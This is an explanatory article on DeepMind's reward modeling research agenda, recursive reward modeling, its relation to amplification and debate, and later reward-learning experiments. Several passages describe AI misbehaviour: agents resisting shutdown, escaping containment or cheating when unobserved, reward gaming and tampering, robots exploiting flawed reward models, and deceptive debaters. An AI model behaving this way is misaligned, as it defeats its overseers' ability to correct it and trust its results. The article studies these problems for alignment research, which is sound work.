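Leike and colleagues also find support in computer science. For example, known algorithms can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed route is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems of this kind are harder to solve than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. This support is weaker than it looks because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture doesn't establish how many useful tasks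 belong to that class.

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating outcomes is often easier than producing them, but they make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If an engineer asks an agent whether a bridge design is safe, the agent only has to output one word, but the engineer may have to redo the whole analysis to check it. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. This works if the user can recognize bad explanations, but training on a person's approval rewards any explanation that persuades them, even if it is wrong.

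Leike returned to the question in 2022, by then at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He gave more exceptions:

- It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine.
- It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, and very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.
- If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code because it may contain a trojan, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

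His evidence in favour included peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

Some outcomes also take too long to judge. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gave the example of an agent that teaches maths to children, where it might take months to get a result to evaluate. For some tasks, people may not know what a good result is. Leike said in his interview that he could judge whether a book of moral philosophy was novel and made intuitive sense, but not whether it had changed his values in the right direction.

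The assumption covers only "many tasks", so these cases don't refute it. But they limit a person's ability to train agents by watching the results when the work is slow, hidden or possibly deceptive, which is where a user would most want reliable oversight.

### One good reward model instead of many fixes

The separation of "what" from "how" goes back to the 2017 paper, where it meant that people didn't have to judge everything the agent did. The agenda gives further reasons to keep it. When an agent misbehaves, researchers can check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. They can also switch to better learning algorithms as the field advances. And the user doesn't have to work out which of a hundred Go moves won the game, as they would when giving demonstrations, because the agent learns that from the reward.

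Leike and colleagues' larger hope was that one good reward model would solve a whole class of safety problems, without a separate fix for each. An agent might stop its user from switching it off, do irreversible damage that its objective doesn't count, cheat when nobody is watching, break out of the system meant to contain it, or create further agents that share none of the user's aims. People can recognise each of these behaviours as unwanted, so a reward model that has learned what the user wants should give them low reward.

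The agenda gives a short proof that a reward function with none of these bad incentives exists. Let H be the set of all histories (records of everything the agent has observed and done) in which the agent avoids these problems. If H isn't empty, define a reward function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far belongs to H, and no reward otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will always stay within H.

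The proof is sound, but it doesn't help much in finding such a function, because writing down H is the user's original problem. Leike and colleagues say that in practice the reward model must still be large enough to represent the function, learn it from a feasible amount of data and generalise correctly, and the agent's behaviour must end up close enough to H.

Shah doubted that the separation was worth having. He noted that learned rewards often fail to generalise, and that the design locks developers into specifying behaviour through a reward function, which people find unintuitive. He suspected that if agents could one day work with natural language, he would not want anyone to translate it into a reward function first. He acknowledged practical advantages, including that teaching a reward often takes less human labour than teaching a behaviour. McKinney and colleagues later found that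 reward models often fail to train a new agent, which supports his doubt about generalisation.

### Five challenges and ten remedies

**Amount of feedback.** With unlimited labels, a reward model could store the right answer for every situation. The practical question is how much it can learn from a limited number. In the 2017 announcement, Leike and colleagues had written that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task was too many for real-world problems. The agenda suggests labeling the cases where the reward model is least certain, and giving feedback at several levels. For a novel, that could mean comments on spelling and fluency in single passages, and on plot and character across the whole book.

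**Feedback distribution.** The reward model also has to be accurate in situations the agent has never been in, since its predictions there affect what the agent tries next. The endless rallies in Pong in 2017 came from this kind of failure. Possible remedies are to collect feedback online, or to detect unfamiliar inputs and let a person decide. A third is to change the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend the data in one way rather than another, because standard networks extrapolate in roughly straight lines and can assign an enormous reward to a sufficiently extreme input.

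Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The CoastRunners agent gamed its reward. Tampering was mostly hypothetical, but players of Super Mario World had found a way to run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could use the same method to raise its score. A more accurate reward model reduces gaming but may do nothing against tampering, which calls for secure software and hardware.

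"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes adversarial training as one defence against gaming. Other agents look for weaknesses in the reward model, and the user labels what they find. The paper acknowledges that this could require too many extra labels to be practical. To guard against tampering, it suggests agents that plan with a learned model of the world and score each imagined future with the current reward model. Such an agent gains nothing by changing its reward model, because it scores the resulting future with the reward model it has now.

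**Unacceptable outcomes.** Even the worst accident in a simulator only requires a restart, but in the real world a cooking robot might use a poisonous ingredient, or a personal assistant might send an email that it should never write. The agent has to learn about these outcomes without causing them. Planning helps with this too, because the agent can encounter a disaster in its model of the world before it acts. The user can also give off-policy feedback, which is feedback on actions the agent has not taken.

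Another option is to block certain actions outright. Leike and colleagues point out that a penalty may not be enough, because larger rewards later can outweigh it, much as had happened in Seaquest. But blocking requires someone to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

Even with a correct reward function, an agent may not learn to maximise it. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, which they define as the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to be pursuing, judging by its behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, even agents trained on the true score fell far short of the demonstrator. They say that the reward model may need tailoring to an agent's weaknesses. A reward model adjusted in this way no longer describes only what the user wants, which blurs the line between "what" and "how".

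Leike and colleagues match their ten remedies to the challenges as follows:

| Challenge | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Feedback distribution | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, planning with a model, blocked actions, adversarial training |
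| Unacceptable outcomes | Off-policy feedback, planning with a model, blocked actions, adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

The agenda presents all of these as directions to explore. Online feedback had the best support, from the 2017 and 2018 experiments. Uncertainty estimates had weaker support because they had not helped to choose clips for human feedback on Atari.

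An agent that avoids all five problems is of limited use if nobody can tell that it does. The agenda therefore proposes safety certificates, which are evidence that could convince an outsider. Examples include a score on a secret test held by a third party and a formal proof that a computer can check. A proof would only be as good as the specification behind it, and if that specification is a learned model, an agent could exploit its errors too.

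### Language and recorded data

In the agenda, DeepMind proposed natural language as a better way to communicate with agents. The user could give an instruction, and the reward model would judge whether the agent had carried it out. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Leike and others had already tried this in a simple grid world, where an agent arranged objects into shapes. Instructions would also arrive through a separate channel, which is easier to protect from forgery than the agent's camera input.

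People could also give feedback in language, as the 2017 announcement had suggested. A person could explain in a sentence what was wrong, and the system would convert the explanation into data for the reward model. Leike and colleagues make a similar point about methods that infer goals from a person's actions. It is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself at eight for several days so that a machine can work out what you want.

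DeepMind's researchers also hoped a reward model that represented situations in language might meet fewer truly unfamiliar inputs and be easier for people to inspect. They added that developers would have to train the network specially for this, without teaching it to produce rationalisations.

The passage on recorded data is shorter. People have already produced huge amounts of video and prose that contain information about human intentions, but most of it is unlabelled. Leike and colleagues suggest either unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from the unlabelled material, or paying people to annotate it. They estimate the cost only of annotation. The films on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours, and labelling them would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour. They mention pretraining only in parentheses, and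 the table lists existing data as a remedy for just one challenge.

The paper also speculates that alignment could be easier for agents that have already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people would then have less to teach them. It discusses pretraining on prose separately and doesn't connect the two ideas. Leike connected them in hindsight in his 2022 essay, writing that large language models "come preloaded" with knowledge of human values, which agents trained from scratch in games would have lacked.

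### Games with the score hidden

Leike and colleagues call their research direction "shovel-ready", meaning that experiments could start right away. As in the Atari experiments, researchers could take any game or simulator that has a score, hide the score from the agent, and have a synthetic oracle, a program that stands in for a human, use it to give feedback. At the end, they could check the reward model against the score.

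The games were stand-ins for economically valuable work. Leike and his co-authors believed that reinforcement learning could, in principle, cover essentially all such work that people do on a computer. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that writing an email, for example, is a sequence of decisions about which pages to open, which links to click and which characters to type.

Experiments with hidden scores are a good way to study reward hacking or how many labels an agent needs, but they leave large parts of the agenda untested. A game's score is an intention already written down, so recovering it is little evidence that an agent can learn vaguer ones. An oracle reads the score instead of judging the outcome, so these experiments can't show whether people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. The agenda also states that simulations have no unacceptable outcomes, so they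 can't test whether an agent would avoid them.

### What if the user is unreliable?

DeepMind's safety team announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018). In response, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued that people are known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations. Just as a neural network can fail on data unlike its training data, a user's judgement might fail if a powerful AI quickly transformed the world around them. Dai thought this might count as a form of reward hacking, but found no mention of it in the agenda.

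Leike agreed that the problem was obviously important and said that DeepMind was thinking about it, but called it "out of the scope of this paper". He wrote that people in the loop have to be aligned themselves, or at least notice when their judgement is unreliable and then defer to another process or ask for help. He defended the focus on one agent and one user by saying that this case was the hardest technical part of alignment.

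Dai didn't accept that boundary, because an unreliable user is a problem even with one agent and one user. He asked readers to imagine a user that is itself an AI, whose goals give sensible answers in familiar cases and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses everywhere else. An agent that maximises those goals could end up in situations where the answers mean nothing. It would still count as aligned under a naive definition, which many people would find unacceptable. Dai suggested the more modest claim that researchers were starting with the easier case of a reliable user, and said they should be clear about what would remain unsolved if they succeeded.

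Dai has the stronger argument. The agenda defines success by the user's intentions, and the first assumption doesn't cover what a reward model should learn when those intentions are confused or missing. Even in a game as simple as Pong, an agent trained on the contractors' labels had learned to drop the ball. Leike's reply partly answers the objection, since a user who notices that a judgement is too difficult can, under the agenda, get help from agents they have already trained.

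## How was recursive reward modeling supposed to work?

Reward modeling needs a person who can tell good results from bad, and for some tasks nobody can do that unaided. According to Leike and colleagues, the result may be highly technical, such as machine code, or too complex to take in, such as a corporate network. Its effects may also take a long time to show, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. The "recursive" part of DeepMind's agenda is using agents already trained to help people evaluate such results.

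Recursive reward modeling is a proposal to train a series of agents (A₁, A₂, A₃, ...). The user trains A₁ by ordinary reward modeling, with direct feedback. They also train A₂ by reward modeling, but examine its work with A₁'s help before giving feedback. A₂ then helps the user judge A₃, and so on. A helper might summarise a large amount of data, interpret the internals of the next agent's network, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off.

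A₁ learns to help judge A₂'s work, which is a different task from A₂'s rather than an easier version of it. The scheme only makes progress if helping to judge is simpler and narrower than A₂'s task, so the agenda's assumption that judging is easier than doing has to hold again for every new agent.

The idea is easier to explain if the agents are trained one after another, but Leike and colleagues thought training them all together might work better in practice. If a helper finished training before the others, it might have to assess kinds of work it had never encountered. The agents could also be copies of a single network.

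### Judging a chip that nobody understands

In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Its output is a huge schematic that even an expert couldn't fully understand. But the user knows that a good chip should, for example, perform many calculations per second and not overheat. So the user trains a helper for each criterion. One helper produces a benchmark result that estimates how fast the chip would run. Another writes a report on the chip's thermal properties. The user combines both into feedback on the design.

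Someone still has to train the helpers, and a thermal report on a complicated chip is itself hard to judge. Leike would therefore ask what makes a good thermal report, and keep splitting up the judging until he reached tasks whose results he could judge himself. His example stops at the report, but a helper at the lowest level might estimate the heat from one small component, which an engineer could check against a measurement.

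The user plans this tree from the top down and trains it from the bottom up:

1. The user trains the agents at the bottom with direct feedback, until their work is satisfactory.
2. With their help, the user judges thermal reports and trains the agent that writes them. The agent that estimates speed gets the same treatment.
3. The chip agent produces designs. The helpers report on some of them, and the user turns each set of reports into a verdict.
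4. A reward model learns to predict these verdicts.
5. The chip agent trains to maximise the reward model's output, as the Atari agents did.

The reward model here substitutes for the whole tree, because it would be impractical to run the tree, with people at every level, on everything the chip agent tries.

The agenda's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Its helpers summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write a good novel.

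The user's list of criteria has to be complete, because nothing constrains what the new agent does about a criterion that is left out. A chip agent whose helpers report only on speed and heat might design a chip that is very expensive to manufacture. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could help here too, with one proposing a way to split up the judging and another pointing out what the proposal omits. By the time of the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike expected human experts to write the breakdown by hand at first. He called agents that propose their own breakdowns "very far future stuff" and thought handwritten ones would be enough for many tasks, with a tree perhaps three to five levels deep.

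### A plan and its worst flaw

The agenda also explains the scheme through an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In ordinary reward modeling, an agent looks for a plan x that the user will approve. Logicians write this as ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is an x that passes the test φ, here the user's verdict. With one helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there must be a plan x that passes for every possible response y from the helper.

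A LessWrong reader commenting on Vika's announcement couldn't see what "for every" had to do with splitting up a task. The reader gave the example of an agent adding 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. It could split this into 1 + 2, 3 + 4 and the sum of the two results, but nothing in that procedure matches the second half of the formula.

Leike replied that the reader was describing a different method, in which a model imitates the way an expert reasons. In recursive reward modeling, one agent does the whole task, and the user breaks only the evaluation into parts. He gave an example in which one agent proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and passes or fails the plan. The planner wins if the plan passes, and the critic wins if it fails. Since the critic will pick the most damaging objection it can find, the planner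 needs a plan that survives every objection. The user has to consider only one, because a plan that survives the worst objection would also survive the rest.

This holds only if the critic finds the worst flaw. Christiano, who also answered in the thread under Vika's post, called the analogy loose because real agents won't find the best move at each step. The analogy also fits some of DeepMind's examples better than others. The helper that reports on a chip's temperature isn't trying to get the design rejected, so it has no incentive to look for the most damaging fact.

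Leike and colleagues take the analogy to suggest that the method could cover a very general range of tasks, since practically every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written as a formula with a finite number of these alternations. That seems too generous, because mathematical formulas often range over infinitely many objects, while the user can only judge plans and objections short enough to read. Some tasks, such as writing a good novel, also aren't formal statements.

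In 2020 the post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that the agenda had understated what the method could solve in theory. It gave a proof that recursive reward modeling can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extended this to problems that take exponential time. (HCH is an idealised tree of people who consult one another.) In these proofs the agent answers questions about single steps of a long computation, and the user grades each answer by comparing it with one derived from the agent's other answers.

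The proofs assume perfectly trained agents. One commenter objected that if nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, arguments about perfect agents don't show that real ones are safe. Another replied that knowing what a method would do at its best is still useful. Both points are fair, but neither proof shows what happens when the agents are slightly wrong.

### Amplification and debate

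OpenAI had published two closely related proposals earlier in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented one of them, iterated amplification, a month before DeepMind's agenda. In this method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, passing those to copies of the current model and combining the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Its answers are random at first, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. After that, the person can use the model for simple questions and tackle slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn.

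Their main example, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system, is similar to the chip example. A person can't easily tell which design is better, and waiting to see how each turns out would take ten years. But copies of the model can estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, and the person can weigh the results.

In the amplification experiments, the model learned by copying the answers of the person and the helpers, whereas in recursive reward modeling it searches for whatever they would rate highly. Leike and colleagues describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that they would use the same variation in many important applications, learning a reward function from the assisted person and training the model to maximise it.

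The choice still matters for safety. A model that imitates people's reasoning is easier to understand and trust, as Leike and his co-authors acknowledged, but it may be less capable. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) makes a similar comparison. Agents trained by recursive reward modeling can come up with ideas that no human would have had and carry out long-term strategies. But the tree of helpers then consists of agents trained to pursue a learned reward, rather than people or close imitations of them, and it is hard to predict what the whole tree would do. If the agents came to prefer different outcomes, they might compete for control of the final result. The *Overview* calls it "a very open question" whether such a tree would be aligned.

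In debate, the other OpenAI proposal, two copies of an agent argue about a question in short turns, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of either point. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

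They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, without people or language. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing them, it sided with the honest one on 88.9 percent of the images.

Leike's planner and critic in effect hold a two-turn debate, a similarity he noted himself. He added that recursive reward modeling keeps the person closer to the process than debate does and doesn't require the agents to communicate in text. Leike and colleagues also questioned whether people can judge a debate accurately if the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The same doubt applies to recursive reward modeling, because its helpers also train on a person's approval.

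### Was it new?

Christiano wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he and Irving thought debate and amplification were nearly equivalent, so probably either both would work or neither would. If recursive reward modeling is a form of amplification, it would probably work or fail along with them. Wei Dai had raised this problem in his first question under Vika's post, where he asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Christiano's, since an earlier post by Christiano had proposed applying reward modeling recursively. If so, Dai was glad that the approach would get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no independent approach to offer.

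"I'm not entirely sure," Leike answered. When his team developed the idea, they had understood amplification to mean imitating expert reasoning, which was quite different. He now found the term so broad that it seemed to cover debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and it wasn't obvious to him what it excluded.

Christiano defined iterated amplification as alternating between two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by letting several copies work on parts of a task, and distillation trains a new, efficient agent from the result. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this definition, though as far as he understood, DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He didn't think debate fitted the definition directly. He also said that he had introduced the framework mainly as a tool for analysis and hoped he hadn't made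 it harder for others to get credit.

When another commenter pointed out that DeepMind's announcement mentioned amplification, Dai said he knew that but still wanted to know what the agenda added to Christiano's earlier post, and whether its authors had read that post. Nobody in the thread answered him directly. On this evidence, the recursive idea wasn't new, though DeepMind had probably reached it separately. DeepMind's version differed in its focus on agents that act in the world.

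### When the helpers make mistakes

Every helper gets some things wrong, and the next agent trains on feedback that includes those mistakes. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small errors lead to larger ones in later agents.

Errors can accumulate across levels. In a hypothetical case where each level is right 95 percent of the time and passes every error on, two levels would be right about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and five levels about 77 percent.

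Real errors might do less damage than the calculation suggests, since a mistake in a thermal report doesn't matter if the chip is too slow anyway. But they might also do more, because the calculation treats mistakes as random, while training pushes an agent toward the ones that earn reward, as it did with the Atari agent in Hero. A mistake by a helper near the bottom of the tree could cause an error in the top reward model that the agent learns to exploit.

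To dampen errors, the agenda suggests training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them, and using ensembles, in which several agents do the same job so that a single mistake doesn't decide the outcome. To continue the illustration, if three helpers at each level are each right 95 percent of the time and the majority decides, each level is right 99.3 percent of the time, and all five levels are right 96 percent of the time. This assumes that the helpers make their mistakes independently, but helpers that learned from the same user's feedback would tend to share that user's blind spots.

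If such measures can keep errors within bounds, and if reward modeling works at each step, Leike and colleagues think one could use induction, as in a mathematical proof, to argue that the whole hierarchy is safe. The first agent is aligned because the user judged it directly, and each aligned agent helps to produce the next. But induction requires every step to fully preserve alignment, so if each step loses a little accuracy, the argument fails unless something makes up the loss.

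OpenAI's amplification experiments provide some encouraging evidence. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, the model has to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle has been repeated up to 63 times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the system first finds where it is after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after another 16. The longest questions are five levels deep. At each level the system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. The model still learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers.

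The puzzles were well suited to the method, though. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split up the problems, and it could look up basic facts without error. In a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a network, the program also checked that a proposed first step was a real connection before relying on it. Few checks that simple exist for judging a chip design or a novel. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they expected later versions to include feedback from people.

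### Why there was no prototype

In December 2019, a year after the agenda appeared, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was "basically only in the idea stage". His team had done little work on how errors accumulate. It was concentrating on ordinary reward modeling, because recursive reward modeling is a tree of ordinary reward modeling steps and can't work unless those steps do.

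He also found it hard to think of a good test, because few tasks met both of the conditions it required. The task had to be too difficult for a person to judge directly, or the helpers would be unnecessary, but easy enough for the systems of the time to learn.

Researchers could create such a task artificially. Leike's example was chess, with the experimenters pretending that no program could tell who had won. An amateur would have to decide from the board whether it was checkmate, which is hard to do quickly. If a helper agent coloured the squares under threat, the amateur could judge the position much more easily and give feedback to the agent that plays.

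Leike didn't think this was worth building. Machines could already play chess, so the result wouldn't add to what AI could do, and it would amount to two separate reward modeling tasks, colouring squares and playing. When the interviewer asked whether it would at least show that the method worked, he said it would be one data point in one domain. The interesting part would be learning how to cope with a training signal that is sometimes wrong, and he thought easier experiments could show how. The 2018 Atari study had already included an experiment like this, in which the oracle gave wrong answers at a chosen rate.

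He may have understated the value of chess as a test. The oracle made random mistakes, but a trained helper might misread the same kind of position every time, and the playing agent could learn to steer towards such positions. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, so researchers could have counted how often the helper's errors led to a wrong final verdict. OpenAI had accepted equally artificial tests for debate and amplification.

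Leike preferred to wait to use recursive reward modeling until his team was running out of tasks that people could judge directly, or until it found a feasible task that people needed help to judge. OpenAI later found such language tasks in summarising whole books and writing critiques.

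## What did DeepMind do with reward learning in games, simulated worlds and robots after 2018?

While recursive reward modeling was on hold, DeepMind's researchers applied ordinary reward modeling to harder environments than Atari. In December 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he had been surprised by how far the method could scale, and that it had worked on every problem his team had tried. At the time, the team was training agents to follow instructions in ordinary language inside 3D worlds built at DeepMind. He considered this much harder than Atari, but said that reward modeling still worked "just fine".

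Leike gave no success rates or label counts, and "every problem" somewhat overstates the results, since his own Atari agents had never learned to surface in Seaquest. Five published studies from 2018 to 2022 give firmer evidence of what the method achieved. Their settings range from a grid of coloured blocks to a real robot arm and a simulated house where people talk to the agent. Leike co-wrote three of the studies. The other two used the most human feedback but share no authors with the 2018 agenda, so matching them to its five challenges takes some interpretation.

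### Instructions in place of a score

The earliest of the five, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018), came out in June, five months before the agenda. It examined whether a network could learn to check that an agent had followed an instruction. At the time, researchers had to write a program to do this, which can be laborious even for a simple command. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks", for example, has many correct results, because the L can be in any position or orientation and other blocks can lie around it.

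The reward model receives an instruction and a picture of the grid, and estimates the probability that the picture shows the instruction carried out. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the estimate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of instructions paired with correct results as positive examples, and on situations the agent has reached as negative examples.

A good agent also reaches correct results, and using these as negative examples teaches the reward model to classify them as wrong. The researchers therefore ranked the agent's situations by the reward model's estimates, discarded the top 75 percent as possible successes, and used only the rest as negative examples. When they discarded fewer, performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

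In the first task, the agent had to put objects next to each other, for example a red circle above a blue square. It succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, about as often as the best agent trained on a programmed reward. The researchers left a tenth of the 990 possible instructions out of training, and the agent followed those as well as the ones it had trained on.

They also tried reusing a frozen reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did on Atari. They made the red squares immovable, and the agent's success rate on instructions involving red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent. Training the agent further with the frozen reward model raised the rate to 69.3 percent, recovering a little over a third of the loss. This is a milder test than the Atari one, because the agent started with a policy that mostly worked.

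The second task was to build shapes, and the researchers wrote no reward function for it. They judged 200 attempts by eye and counted 58 percent as correct. The agent succeeded 92 percent of the time with four blocks on the grid but only 24 percent with eight, because the extra blocks got in its way.

This work bears mostly on the agenda's question of how much feedback is needed. A single reward model covered hundreds of tasks, whereas each Atari game had needed its own. But the best results on the first task required more than 100,000 examples, and 8,000 examples gave only 60 percent. A program generated the examples for the shapes, but in a real application people would have to find or label such examples. Most of the instructions were also in a formal notation rather than English.

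In this experiment, the agent receives instructions in language, and the reward model scores the arrangement of blocks. The 3D agents that Leike described also took instructions in language and were not judged on text. By contrast, the language models that OpenAI began training on human preferences in 2019 produced the text that people judged.

### Curves drawn over robot videos

Unlike a game, a robot arm has no built-in score for researchers to hide. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the need for reward modeling was most obvious to people in robotics. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind had published a system for robots in September 2019, in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. They wanted an arm to learn new tasks from stored recordings, because a real arm can't practise faster than real time.

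DeepMind kept more than 400 hours of recordings of a robot arm, whether a person, a trained policy or a program making random movements controlled it. To teach a new task, a person steers the arm through it several times. Annotators then watch a sample of the recordings and draw a curve under each video to show how close the arm is to finishing. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

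A curve is a series of scores, and in the 2017 experiments people had given scores less consistently than comparisons. Similarly, the people annotating the robot videos agreed on which moments were better than others but used different scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model largely on the order of the moments, which in effect turned each curve into many comparisons. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model was trained to score the first frame at least 0.1 higher.

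The reward model then scores every stored recording, including those of other tasks, and the policy trains on the scored recordings without moving the arm. The annotators drew curves for 894 recordings of lifting a green object, 1,201 of stacking it on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. Each recording lasts up to 20 seconds, so the curves cover at most 15 hours of video.

The arm lifted the object in 80 percent of trials and stacked it in 60 percent. With objects it had never encountered, it lifted them in 50 percent of trials and stacked them in 40 percent. Each of these percentages comes from only ten starting positions, so small differences between them mean little. The cloth result, 74 percent, comes from 50 trials. When the policy trained only on recordings of its own task, it failed almost every time, a difference too large to be chance. Old recordings of other tasks were usable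 only because the reward model could score them for the new task, which is good evidence for the agenda's suggestion of using existing data to reduce the amount of feedback needed.

The robot also exploited its reward model. Early policies often produced what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", undesired behaviours that the reward model scored highly. An annotator would then draw curves for some recordings of these behaviours, and the researchers would train a new reward model and a new policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. The corrections came from people rather than from an oracle, as on Atari, but the paper doesn't measure how often delusions occurred or how many remained.

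In a separate experiment, the arm learned to plug a USB stick into a computer while a person corrected the reward model. Training started from 100 demonstrations, and the person drew about 65 more curves as it ran. The average success rate over three repetitions passed 80 percent within eight hours.

Drawing curves works when a person can tell at a glance how far along a task is. Cabi and colleagues expected the curves to be hard to draw for tasks where speed matters, or for repeated motions such as walking.

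Two follow-ups tried to reduce the need for human judgement. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, trained reward models for a simulated arm on a few annotated recordings and many unannotated ones. This approach had helped little on Atari, but here it worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used no reward annotations and instead trained the reward model to tell an expert's recordings from the rest.

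### Feedback on things that have not happened

More curves can fix a delusion only after the robot has acted on it. That is acceptable when the worst result is a dropped block, but the agenda's fourth challenge concerns outcomes that should not happen even once. Leike and colleagues had suggested asking the user about generated videos of hypothetical situations, but they worried that the videos might leave out important details or make no sense to a person.

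In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) turned the suggestion into a method called ReQueST. The agent first learns a model of how its environment responds to actions. ReQueST uses this model to invent behaviour, the user judges it, and the reward model learns from those judgements. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) gave driving a mobile robot into a ditch as an example of what the agent should learn to avoid without trying it.

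The experiments used simulated users and simple settings, mainly navigation on a flat map and a car-racing game. ReQueST safely trained the reward model to detect unsafe states, and its reward models carried over to new starting conditions better than those of earlier methods. Because the users were simulated, the experiments couldn't test whether a person would understand the invented videos.

Leike's interview appeared three days after DeepMind's post about ReQueST. When asked what safety work he was most excited to see in the next five years, he described an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a reward model trained on human feedback. Researchers could use it to study problems such as reward tampering. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues built a similar agent in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), using ReQueST with feedback from real people.

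The agent moves around a 3D arena with three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe. Training takes four steps:

1. Twenty contractors explore the arena for eight hours each, trying not to fall off. A network learns from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions.
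2. The network generates 500 short videos from random actions. A contractor draws reward curves for them, and the reward model trains on the curves.
3. The program searches for actions to which the reward model gives especially high or low reward, and generates 200 more videos from them. This is meant to expose errors that the agent might exploit. The contractor draws curves for these too.
4. The agent enters the real arena. It imagines 128 random courses of action, carries out the first half of the best one, and plans again.

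People spent 160 hours on the exploration and ten hours drawing the curves, so most of the human work went into showing the agent how the world behaves rather than into judging.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before learning not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by the contractors while exploring. These results answer the worry about the videos, at least for an arena this simple.

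Less of the reward came from human judgement than the method's description suggests. The researchers told the contractors to draw higher rewards the closer the agent was to an apple, so an agent that maximised this reward would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. To get the agent to eat the apples, Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus, which it received when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. Reward modeling was supposed to make such hand-written rules unnecessary. When the contractors instead labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten.

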